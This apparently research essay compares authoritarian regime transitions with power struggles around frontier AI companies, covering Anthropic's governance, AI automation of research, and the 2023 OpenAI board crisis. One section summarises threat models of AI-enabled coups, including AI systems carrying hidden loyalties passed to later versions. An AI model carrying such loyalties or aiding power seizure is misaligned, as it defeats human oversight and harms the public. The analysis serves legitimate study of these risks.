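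Security officials are not always hardliners. Kiszczak, who negotiated for the Polish government, also ran the secret police. South Africa's civilian intelligence chief was talking to Mandela in prison in 1988, while other parts of the security forces were helping to arm the ANC's rivals. People who collect intelligence may be the first to learn that repression is failing.

Stepan and Juan Linz later extended the argument to other kinds of regime. In *Actors and Contexts* (1996), they argued that the type of elite running the state affects whether that elite can negotiate and what it can keep.

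| Who runs the state | What might lead them out | What they can keep |
|---|---|---|
| A hierarchical military | Senior officers decide that governing is damaging the army. | A great deal. They remain part of the state and still control its weapons. |
| A military group outside the normal hierarchy, such as a junta of colonels | Senior officers remove them to restore the chain of command. | Less. The army may let a new government put them on trial. |
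| Civilians, including a communist party | They have links to society and may expect to win elections. | Less than an army. A defeated party has no armed organization of its own. |
| A personal ruler and his circle | Usually an uprising, an assassination or an armed revolt. | Very little by negotiation, though the ruler's associates may seize power after him. |

A disciplined army can keep much of its power when it gives up government, as Chile's did. General Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988, but according to Munck and Leff, the terms of his departure included eight more years as army commander, a lifetime senate seat, nine appointed senators and an electoral law that favored his supporters. Poland's Communists also negotiated from office and had guaranteed themselves a majority, but they had no comparable protection once their allies deserted them.

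### Which regimes splits bring down

Geddes set out to explain why scholars of Latin America kept finding splits at the start of transitions while scholars of Africa and Eastern Europe did not. She collected data on 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries, excluding monarchies. Each regime existed in 1946 or began later, lasted at least three years, and governed a country with a million or more people.

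She sorted the regimes by who controlled policy and appointments. In a military regime, a group of officers chooses the leader and has some influence on policy. In a single-party regime, the party controls careers and has some power over its leader. In a personalist regime, one individual decides who gets office, even if he is a military officer or has founded a party. Some regimes were mixtures, and the table includes only the pure types.

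| | Military | Personalist | Single-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of regimes that had ended | 9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| Average share ending in each five-year period, 1945–1994 | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Share still in power in 1998 | 11% | 16% | 50% |
| Average change in income per head in the year before the regime fell | +0.4% | −0.5% | about −4% |

Geddes explained the difference by what insiders lose when a regime ends. Most professional soldiers value the army's unity above holding office, and the worst outcome for them is a civil war between its factions. In one of her examples, most officers prefer to stay in the barracks and a minority wants to govern. The minority gets 5 if the whole army governs, 4 if the whole army stays in the barracks, and −20 if it tries to take power alone. The majority gets 5 if the whole army stays in the barracks and 4 if the whole army governs.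 Each faction would rather follow the other than fight it. When quarrels over government threaten to divide the army, officers can restore its unity by leaving office, and most of them keep their rank and salary.

Party officials, unlike soldiers, cannot return to the barracks if they give up power. Their factions quarrel over policy and leadership too, but all of them do better while the party rules, so most officials stay out of the quarrel and wait to see who wins. The followers of a personal ruler depend on him even more, since a faction he expels may face poverty, exile, prison or murder. They tend to desert only when he can no longer pay them. But of the 51 personalist regimes in the data, only four survived for more than a short time after their founder's death or removal.

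Military and personalist regimes also differed in what followed them. Geddes found that 31 percent of transitions from military rule produced stable democracies and another 43 percent produced short-lived, unstable or restricted ones. Only 16 percent of collapsed personalist regimes were followed by stable democracy, and 49 percent by a new dictatorship. Countries under military rule were richer on average, which explains part of the gap, but the difference was still statistically significant after she controlled for wealth.

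The figures fit her explanation but don't prove it, because she counted how long regimes lasted, not how often their leaders split. The data also include only 3 to 15 military regimes in any five-year period. Even so, the figures are a reason to be cautious about generalizing from Brazil, the only one of the four successful openings above that took place under a military regime. Huntington classed Franco's Spain as a personal dictatorship, Poland had a ruling party, and South Africa's elected whites-only government does not fit any of the types well. Spain opened after its dictator had died, and Poland after the threat of Soviet invasion had begun to fade.

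Geddes was also skeptical about pacts. Explicit pacts were rare, and scholars tend to study the ones that lasted. She cited a 1971 Honduran agreement, modeled on a successful Colombian one, that ended in a coup the next year. Amnesties seemed to matter less over time than the negotiators had expected, since few new democracies prosecuted more than a handful of people, with or without an amnesty. South Korea punished its former military rulers severely, although they had left power in a strong position.

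### Pressure from below

Many scholars think the emphasis on elites reverses the order of events, and that pressure from below comes first. Ruth Berins Collier and James Mahoney argued in 1997 that strikes and labor protest had destabilized the dictatorships in Spain, Peru and Argentina before the rulers had any plan to leave. In Brazil, where the rulers did have a plan, unions pushed the transition further than the rulers intended. Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle, whose study of 42 African countries Geddes relied on, found that transitions there more often began from below, with rulers resisting as long as they could.

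Elisabeth Wood's *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) explained how pressure from below might produce softliners. On this account, the split was real and mattered, but poor people had caused it. In South Africa and El Salvador, years of strikes or insurgency made repression expensive for the business owners who had once benefited from it, and they began to press the government to settle. South African executives flew to Zambia to meet the exiled ANC in 1985, more than four years before de Klerk legalized it.

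Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, tried to measure how common such pressure was. They found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of transitions between 1980 and 2000. With Teo, they extended the count to 2008. They counted a transition only if protest by disadvantaged people threatened the rulers' hold on office and either drove them out or made repression so damaging to them that they compromised. By that rule, 42 of the 79 transitions (53 percent) in one standard list of democracies qualified, as did 36 of 73 (49 percent) in another. The qualifying cases include Brazil, Poland and South Africa.

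These shares may overstate or understate the public's role, depending on the question. Haggard and colleagues marked 17 of the 42 cases as ambiguous, often because the protesters were middle-class or had grievances that were not economic. Those doubts matter little if the question is only whether outsiders moved first, but foreign pressure, the other source of doubt, matters more. The shares could also understate the public's role because the "elite-led" group includes cases where people protested in large numbers about something other than inequality. Using a looser test, Treisman found reports of popular mobilization before 75 to 84 percent of democratizations, depending on the definition.

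The two lists also disagree about which transitions occurred and when. *Democratization During the Third Wave*, a later review by Haggard and Kaufman (2016), reported that only 55 percent of the transitions in the first list appeared in the second within two years of the same date. The rough finding that mass pressure was important in about half of the cases, and not obviously so in the rest, is therefore more reliable than an exact percentage.

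### Opening from strength

Dan Slater and Joseph Wong proposed almost the opposite explanation in *The Strength to Concede* (2013), that a ruling party may open the regime because it is confident. They argued that a party is most likely to do so when it has passed its peak and received some warning, such as a poor election result, but still has enough money, organization and support to expect to win a fair vote. Taiwan is their clearest example. The Nationalist Party tolerated a new opposition party in 1986, ended martial law in 1987, and won the first direct presidential election in 1996. It lost the presidency in 2000 and won it back in 2008.

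This account fits parties better than armies, which cannot run for election as armies. It also doesn't require softliners to defeat hardliners, since leaders might agree that opening is a good bet. Mainwaring had already noticed that success, like failure, can divide rulers, because it convinces some of them that they have little to lose by opening.

But a confident ruling party may open the regime only partway. According to Geddes, most single-party governments had legalized opposition parties by 1998, and six had stayed in office after holding elections that outside observers called free and fair. Two of the six, the ruling parties of Mexico and Taiwan, lost the presidency in 2000. In their review, Haggard and Kaufman warned against assuming that such half-open governments were on their way to democracy.

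### Opening by mistake

Treisman asked how often rulers had meant to give up power. He examined 270 democratizations between 1800 and 2015 under eight definitions and wrote an account of each. He counted a mistake when the evidence suggested that the rulers had probably chosen an action worse for their survival than an available alternative, and that this choice had contributed to the outcome. Averaged across the definitions, 74 percent of cases involved at least one mistake. In 23 percent the rulers seemed to have chosen democracy deliberately, and in 3 percent they fell without a clear error.

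Pinochet was so sure of winning his referendum that his advisers made fraud difficult. Argentina's General Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, believing that Britain would not fight. Gorbachev set out to revive the Communist Party. Treisman classed Gorbachev among the rulers whose concessions strengthened their opponents. Przeworski had modeled this process, and Treisman found it in only 8 to 12 percent of democratizations.

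His results support the idea that splits open regimes more than they first appear to. The most common error, present in 19 to 30 percent of cases, was needlessly antagonizing the army or security services. In another 12 to 22 percent, the ruler alienated civilian supporters. These errors divided the ruling group, although often over issues other than sharing power. Paraguay's General Alfredo Stroessner fell to a coup in 1989 after he had groomed his son to succeed him and reshuffled officers without taking away their troops. The coup's leader then called an election and won it.

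Treisman acknowledged that his method has limits. He studied only dictatorships that democratized, so he could not say how many rulers made the same mistakes and survived. Judging a decision to be a mistake also requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, and decisions look worse after they fail. A second reader checked 14 of the cases using the same sources and mostly agreed with him. Defenders of the older theory can also say that Przeworski's models already depended on such misjudgments.

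### Cause or symptom?

Argentina's 1983 transition could support any of these accounts. Unions had mobilized against the junta during an economic crisis, and Haggard and colleagues judged that the unions were pivotal in widening the division between hardliners and softliners. Galtieri seized the Falkland Islands partly to relieve that tension. After Argentina's defeat, the navy and air force withdrew from the junta and the army arranged elections. Scholars can agree on all these events and still differ on whether the transition began with the strikes, the invasion or the split.

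Defenders of O'Donnell and Schmitter can reply that protest still depends on insiders to change a regime. In Benin in 1990, the government could no longer pay its employees, and students, teachers and civil servants filled the streets. After the army refused to support more repression, President Mathieu Kérékou called the conference that replaced his government. Senior officers abandoned Bangladesh's ruler the same year, and part of the Philippine military turned against Ferdinand Marcos in 1986.

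That reply defends the claim by weakening it. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd may have no view about sharing power, and if every refusal counts as a split, almost any regime that falls will have had one. The stronger version, in which softliners start the process by choosing to open the regime, requires evidence that they acted before they came under pressure.

The order of events provides some evidence. In Brazil, Geisel began to loosen controls in 1974, four years before the great strikes, so softliners did start the liberalization there. They did not intend the transition, which owed much to later elections, strikes and rallies. In Poland and South Africa, mass movements came years before the offer to negotiate. But the order of events is not enough to settle the question, because rulers may open early to head off protests they expect. Minutes, diaries and intelligence reports can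 help show what they feared at the time.

Another test is to look for a change of leader that outside pressure did not cause. Botha and de Klerk governed South Africa under the same sanctions, and Botha's stroke helped bring de Klerk to power. De Klerk began opening the regime within months. This suggests that it mattered who was in charge, but the Berlin Wall also fell during those months, which made white South Africans less afraid of the ANC's communist allies.

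The best evidence would come from a list of splits that includes those that did not open the regime. Scholars who start from successful transitions will find divisions in most of them, since most governments are divided about something, so they would also need to know how many divided regimes stayed closed. Such a list would be hard to compile, because softliners who lose have good reason to keep quiet. Much of what is known about Zhao's side of the argument in 1989 comes from tapes he recorded secretly under house arrest, which his friends smuggled out and published after his death.

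## How closely do AI companies and governments resemble such regimes?

The softliners who opened dictatorships were inside the regime, controlled something it needed, wanted to let outsiders share in decisions, and could find outsiders willing to bargain. Three groups around frontier AI might play the same part: safety staff who disagree with company leaders, directors who disagree with chief executives, and civilian officials who disagree with the security services. All are insiders with some leverage, but it is much less certain that they want to let outsiders share in decisions.

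### Safety staff and company leaders

Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study how to make them behave as intended, and advise leaders on whether to release them. They are insiders because the company relies on their work, but few belong to the small group that makes the final decision on release. So they are closer to Xu Qinxian, the Chinese general who could only refuse an order, than to Geisel, who could dismiss the generals opposing him.

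A refusal to work puts pressure on leaders mainly when it delays something they want to do. If the people who train the models walked out, the company might be unable to build its next model, but if the people who test the models walked out, leaders could release the next one sooner. Losing well-known safety researchers would still hurt the company, because they help it recruit staff and reassure customers. Safety staff would have far more leverage if a law or a binding contract required their tests before each release, because their refusal would then stop the launch.

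Softliners at AI companies can look for allies among legislators, journalists and outside scientists. But confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell these people, and the most persuasive evidence is often a trade secret. Softliners also differ from one another in their aims. One researcher may want an independent panel to approve releases, while another only wants the chief executive to take her advice more often. The second researcher wants more influence within the existing arrangement, and may lose interest in outside allies once she has it.

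### Boards and executives

A company's directors belong to its ruling group and can normally dismiss the chief executive, whereas few softliners could remove a dictator. This power is useful only if staff and investors will stay under a replacement.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors, but its control of the board can be weaker than that suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the board shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant and the chief executive could break ties, so the three directors chosen by the trust would have lost a vote against the other three.

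Directors have duties to the company, its shareholders and sometimes a stated mission, but none of these duties requires them to let the public decide anything. A board can replace a reckless chief executive with a careful one without giving the public any more power, just as an authoritarian regime can change rulers. Directors can talk to regulators and large investors, though they too must protect the company's secrets. Unlike the staff, they can usually write an outside veto into the company's charter if the shareholders consent.

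### Civilian agencies and security services

Within a government, the split between the science and commerce ministries and the military and intelligence agencies only loosely resembles the one between softliners and hardliners, because the motives differ. Brazil's security services feared prosecution for torture. Officials who use AI for defense mostly have no such crimes to hide, and they favor secrecy because they worry about foreign rivals.

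Civilian and security agencies both have leverage because they control budgets, purchases and expertise that the head of government needs. Neither kind consistently supports or opposes sharing power. A commerce ministry may want to leave AI companies alone, while an intelligence agency that has seen how easily spies could steal a model may press for independent inspections. Civilian officials can usually work more openly with legislators, scientists and the press than security officials can. But the head of government can overrule or reorganize either kind of agency.

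### Caution and openness

Insiders who urge caution about how fast to build and release powerful AI are not necessarily softliners. Softliners favor openness, which here concerns who makes the decisions. The people in the table are hypothetical.

| | Keep decisions inside | Share decisions or access with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Go more slowly | A safety researcher wants one careful company to guard its models closely and tell outsiders little, because she expects them to leak secrets or start a race. | A policy director wants an independent panel to approve each release, with no way for the company to overrule it. |
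| Go faster | A chief executive wants to launch on schedule and lobbies against outside testing. | An engineer opposes regulation and wants to publish the models so that anyone can run and modify them. |

The safety researcher is a hardliner about control and the policy director is a softliner, but both might sign the same petition for a delay. They would differ if the independent panel existed and voted to release a model that both consider unsafe. The policy director would object but accept the decision, while the researcher would conclude that the panel had been a mistake. Her position resembles that of the Polish officials in Przeworski's account, who saw no sense in a procedure that might select the wrong policy.

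If the researcher wins, control may tighten. She might persuade the chief executive to delay a model by six months and tell only 50 employees that it exists. That could make the model safer, but fewer people would be able to object to what the company does with it.

An engineer who wants to publish a model is only partly like a softliner. Publishing a model is more permanent than a regime's concession, because nobody can recall the model afterward. It gives outsiders control over how they use that model, especially if they can afford the chips to run it, but no say in what the company builds next.

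People can change their minds about openness without becoming less cautious. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described his own change of mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. He had opposed openness because he expected it to cause a race that the least careful or most aggressive developer would win. He later decided that developers would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He noted that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also hoped that good people would build AGI first, but came to think that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

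Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish how capable their internal models are, explain publicly why they believe the models are safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study them. Employees could criticize the safety argument publicly without asking permission. He would still keep the models away from terrorists. But he acknowledged that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. His plan therefore consists of procedural rights, which a company could withdraw if it had only granted them voluntarily. One commenter doubted that publicity would spread power. The commenter argued that the US government would probably take control of such a system if developers told the world about it, and that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into instructions for an AI.

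### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a junta, a company operates under a state. The company can't imprison its critics, legislators can regulate it, and courts can enforce its contracts. Outsiders therefore don't have to wait for a split inside the company before they act, and a dissenting employee may be able to go to a regulator. This helps only if officials hear about a problem in time and choose to act. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a new capability exists and when the company announces it. He also predicted that the leaders of a secret AGI project would bring in the president early, so that he would regard any later whistleblower as a traitor. The state would then be helping the company's leaders against the softliners inside the company.

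Dissenting employees can also leave more easily. An engineer can move to another developer, and may earn more there, but a colonel can't take his skills to a rival army. This makes the engineer's threat to resign believable and limits how badly her employer can treat her. However, when she leaves, the models, chips and customers stay with the leaders she opposed. A group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, which gave OpenAI a competitor. Competition spreads power among companies, but outsiders did not gain a vote in either of them.

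Unlike most soldiers and officials in an authoritarian regime, employees of AI companies often own part of the institution they work for. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), its shares closed at $88.91 on November 20. At that price, an engineer with 20,000 shares would have about $1.8 million. If a public fight over safety cut the price by a tenth, she would lose about $180,000, and so would any colleague she asked to join her who held as many shares. This gives employees a reason to avoid a fight, much as party officials have in a single-party regime. Once she has sold her shares, though, she can afford to lose her job, so the same wealth may later make dissent easier.

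The strongest objection to the comparison is that no excluded population negotiates with an AI company. Spain's rulers could negotiate with the Communist Party, and Poland's with Solidarity. The people an AI model might put out of work or injure have no common organization, and many don't think of themselves as excluded. With no strike to call off, they also have little to offer in a pact.

Legislatures, unions or professional bodies could perhaps bargain for them. Kokotajlo suggested that the leaders of an AGI project might hold on to power because they feared being tried for reckless decisions made along the way. A legislature could offer them limited legal protection in return for an independent veto over releases, much as opposition parties offered generals an amnesty. Like the generals, the leaders would worry that a later majority might repeal the protection.

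Elected governments differ from dictatorships because voters can already remove the people in charge. A civil servant who defies an elected president's lawful order in the name of openness may be taking power away from the public. The comparison with hardliners and softliners therefore applies only when the usual controls don't work on a decision, for instance because it is secret or because its effects would become irreversible before the next election. In those cases, an official who tells a legislative committee about a hidden program is more like a softliner than one who quietly blocks it.

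### What kind of regime is a founder-led company?

Geddes found that splits are most dangerous to military regimes. A company where one founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, most resembles the regimes she calls personalist. He can replace directors who oppose him, and his executives owe their jobs to him.

Anthropic is harder to classify because its founders share control with the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the company sold shares, describes a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that shareholders decide. The seven co-founders hold it jointly, and it gives them no extra claim on profits. Their voting power also has little to do with how much of the company they own. Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) repeated a report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive,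 owned only about 2 percent. The trust still elects a majority of the board, so the founders do not control every appointment.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes divide the same way as the public's shares. A split among the founders would therefore give the decision to other shareholders, although the founders would still have some say because they each hold about 240 million ordinary shares. This is a more direct link between division and opening than O'Donnell and Schmitter found in any dictatorship, but it benefits investors, not the wider public.

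Ordinary employees at Anthropic have a separate class of shares that can vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees would have leverage in a dispute between the founders and the trust, but they could use it to help remove the trust as an outside check as well as to defend it.

With seven founders sharing control, Anthropic looks more like a small committee at the head of a ruling party than a personal dictatorship. Its employees have the same reasons as party officials to avoid a fight. They can also leave and practice their profession elsewhere, much as soldiers can return to the barracks. But officers who returned to the barracks took the army out of government, whereas the founders still govern the company after engineers leave. Military regimes, which gave the theory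 its best evidence, are therefore the poorest match for a founder-led company.

If a company's founders behaved like the rulers of Geddes's personalist and single-party regimes, the times to watch would be a succession or a shortage of money. Anthropic's rules provide for a succession. The founders' special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. The analogy is weak beyond this, because a founder who loses control of a company remains free and usually rich, while a deposed dictator may be killed.

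### Could AI remove the need for cooperation?

Every softliner described so far had leverage because rulers needed other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. All three worked at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson also explained the argument in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

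Davidson and his colleagues argue that people who want to seize power without AI need soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people may refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems could fight, administer and work as well as people do, whoever controlled the systems could seize power without such help. The researchers describe three ways this might happen. A leader might openly deploy AI that is loyal to him personally, somebody might build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan and hack.

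This matters for softliners because replacing people who might refuse orders with machines that obey always makes repression safer for the rulers. Suppose a crackdown needs ten commanders, each 95 percent likely to obey, and a single refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That is below the two thirds at which repression became the better choice in the earlier example, so rulers with those preferences would accept a transition. If machines that always obey replace eight of the ten, the chance rises to about 90 percent, and the rulers choose repression. Real commanders watch one another, so 60 percent is only a rough figure, but the replacement would still make repression safer.

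Hadshar developed the argument in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She said that people have leverage because their labor is valuable and rulers can't confiscate it, and that most people will lose this leverage if AI can do all economically useful work. She expected the same change inside organizations, where leaders might replace employees with loyal AI systems, or one faction might gain power over another. A chief executive could have the current AI build a secret loyalty into the next version, which would pass it on to later versions. If that company also supplied the government, its chief executive might eventually control systems that the army relied on.

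She thought a slower route was also possible, without a coup. Elections would continue, but a few people with the best AI would shape public opinion, choose candidates and make deals until the results decided very little. No general would have to order troops into the streets, so there might be no obvious moment for anyone to refuse.

Hadshar said she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving. The argument depends on AI doing nearly all human work and on a few groups having much better systems than everyone else. If several companies and governments kept roughly equal systems, each could resist the others. Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and his colleagues recommended. Such a system might be a more dependable check than a frightened conscript. But it would refuse only what its developers had taught it to refuse, so its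 value as a check would depend heavily on who wrote those rules and who could verify them.

For now, people have to build the systems. An engineer could refuse to write a hidden loyalty into a model, or could report a colleague who wrote one. In Hadshar's example, AI builds the systems, so this protection is gone. That is a reason to look at how much AI research the companies have already handed over to AI.

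### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude do?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about Claude, its AI model. Claude was writing 80 percent of its own code in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and about 90 percent by October, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about the share-sale filing.

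In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included an estimate of AI's role in AI research and development as a whole, not just in writing code. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude investigate how employees and AI did each kind of work. A separate Claude evaluator then rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

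| Measure of Claude's part in Anthropic's AI research and development | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Work that Claude led, February 2026 | Under 1% |
| Work that Claude led, August 2026 | About 26% |
| Work in which Claude at least collaborated, August 2026 | Over 90% |
| Work that Claude did with full autonomy, August 2026 | None |

Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person only supervises. The figures show that employees had handed much of their work to Claude within six months, though a person remained involved in all of it. They do not measure how much the company would lose if its employees refused to continue.

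How much is lost when people refuse to work depends on whether anyone or anything can replace them. Suppose that releasing a model takes ten steps and AI does nine, but only a few engineers know how to do the tenth. Those engineers can stop the release. If AI could do the tenth step nearly as well, their refusal would lower the quality only slightly. In both cases, AI's share of the work before they refused would be 90 percent.

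The share of code that AI writes is an especially poor measure of researchers' leverage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code. A better measure would be how well AI makes the choices that now require an experienced researcher. The Next Web described an Anthropic experiment that tested Claude on difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. If that trend continues, researchers will lose leverage even if their job titles and salaries stay the same.

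METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether automation is speeding up Anthropic's progress and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to help from AI.

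A company that AI has sped up may depend more on each remaining employee for a while, since it loses more output when an engineer who directs many AI agents leaves. A small staff would also find it easier to agree to refuse together. But leaders could more easily choose a small staff for loyalty, pay it well and watch it closely.

Fewer people may also see what is happening. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flagged about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious went to human reviewers. Software can catch problems that no human team would have time to find, but employees who never see a record can't object to what is in it.

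Outsiders know even less. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. METR had much better access than most, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was a cautious one, that the details could help other developers move faster, but the redactions also left the company in control of what the public could learn.

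## What did the 2023 OpenAI board crisis show?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave. By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The crisis set the people with legal authority over an AI company against the people whose work it needed, so it is a good test of how strong each kind of leverage is.

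The public knew little about the board's reasons until Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued OpenAI, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but by then most of the people involved had testified under oath. They were recalling events from about two years earlier, and some had money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, still owned OpenAI shares and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

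### What the board could do on paper

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company under its own control, to raise money for computing power. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 term sheet that warned investors that the directors owed their legal duties only to the nonprofit. The term sheet advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

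The directors therefore did not need anyone's permission to replace the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reported the testimony of Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur on the board. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investor pressure, but it depended on executives keeping the board informed.

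Three directors had left OpenAI's board earlier in the year, so six remained by November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were McCauley, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until the departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Removing Altman took four votes out of six, so it needed Sutskever and all three outside directors. Like the generals in Przeworski's imaginary junta, Sutskever waited until he could count on enough colleagues.

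### The case against Altman

The directors had spent much of 2023 arguing about who should join them. Heath (2026) published extracts from the depositions in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The board had considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said that Altman stalled, generally proposed people with startup experience instead, and helped deadlock the board.

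Altman also tried to reduce the opposition on the board. In April 2023 he told the board that D'Angelo should step down because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company sold access to chatbots, including those of OpenAI's competitors. But the directors had already agreed that only training such models would disqualify someone, and his company didn't train them. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to oversee them more actively.

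Toner became a target in October, after she published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley denied having said so. Sutskever had supported Toner's removal at one point.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Altman a written list of her own complaints in September 2022, including that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos. She later passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever. At the outside directors' request, he turned the material into a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just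 find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever testified that it hadn't occurred to him to check her accounts with the other people they named. One section said that Altman had lied about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati confirmed this under oath. Altman had told her that the legal department considered a review unnecessary, but Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, gave her a different account, so she made sure the model went through review. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had never known whether the review took place, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

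McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal:

- Altman had delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that OpenAI's safety reviewers had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when they had not approved them all.
- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India began without a review by the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.
- He had not told the directors before the company released ChatGPT.
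- He had misreported McCauley's view of Toner.
- He had misreported the legal department's advice on GPT-4 Turbo.

Five of the six involved safety or a product release. In most of them, though, the directors' complaint was that Altman had hidden or misstated something, not that he had released a dangerous model.

### From dismissal to return

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They had not asked Altman or Brockman for their side of the story. Toner acknowledged in testimony that they had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor either, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

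On Friday the directors told Altman they were firing him. In his account of the call, reported by Lopatto and Field (2026), they would say only that he had not been consistently candid with them. He said that when he warned that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, they replied that it was too late to stop. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people quit that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

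The remaining executives warned the directors that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and so defeat its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think these were such circumstances.

By Saturday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had his lawyers preparing papers to set up a new company for Altman and anyone who followed him. OpenAI's directors had begun talking to Altman about a possible return. They were also talking to Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI in 2021, about a merger.

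Sutskever and Toner gave different impressions of those talks. Sutskever remembered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side had approached the other first. There was a brief call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" with the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Both accounts could be honest, since a director who was only willing to consider a merger might have looked enthusiastic to a colleague who strongly disliked the idea. According to Sutskever, the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

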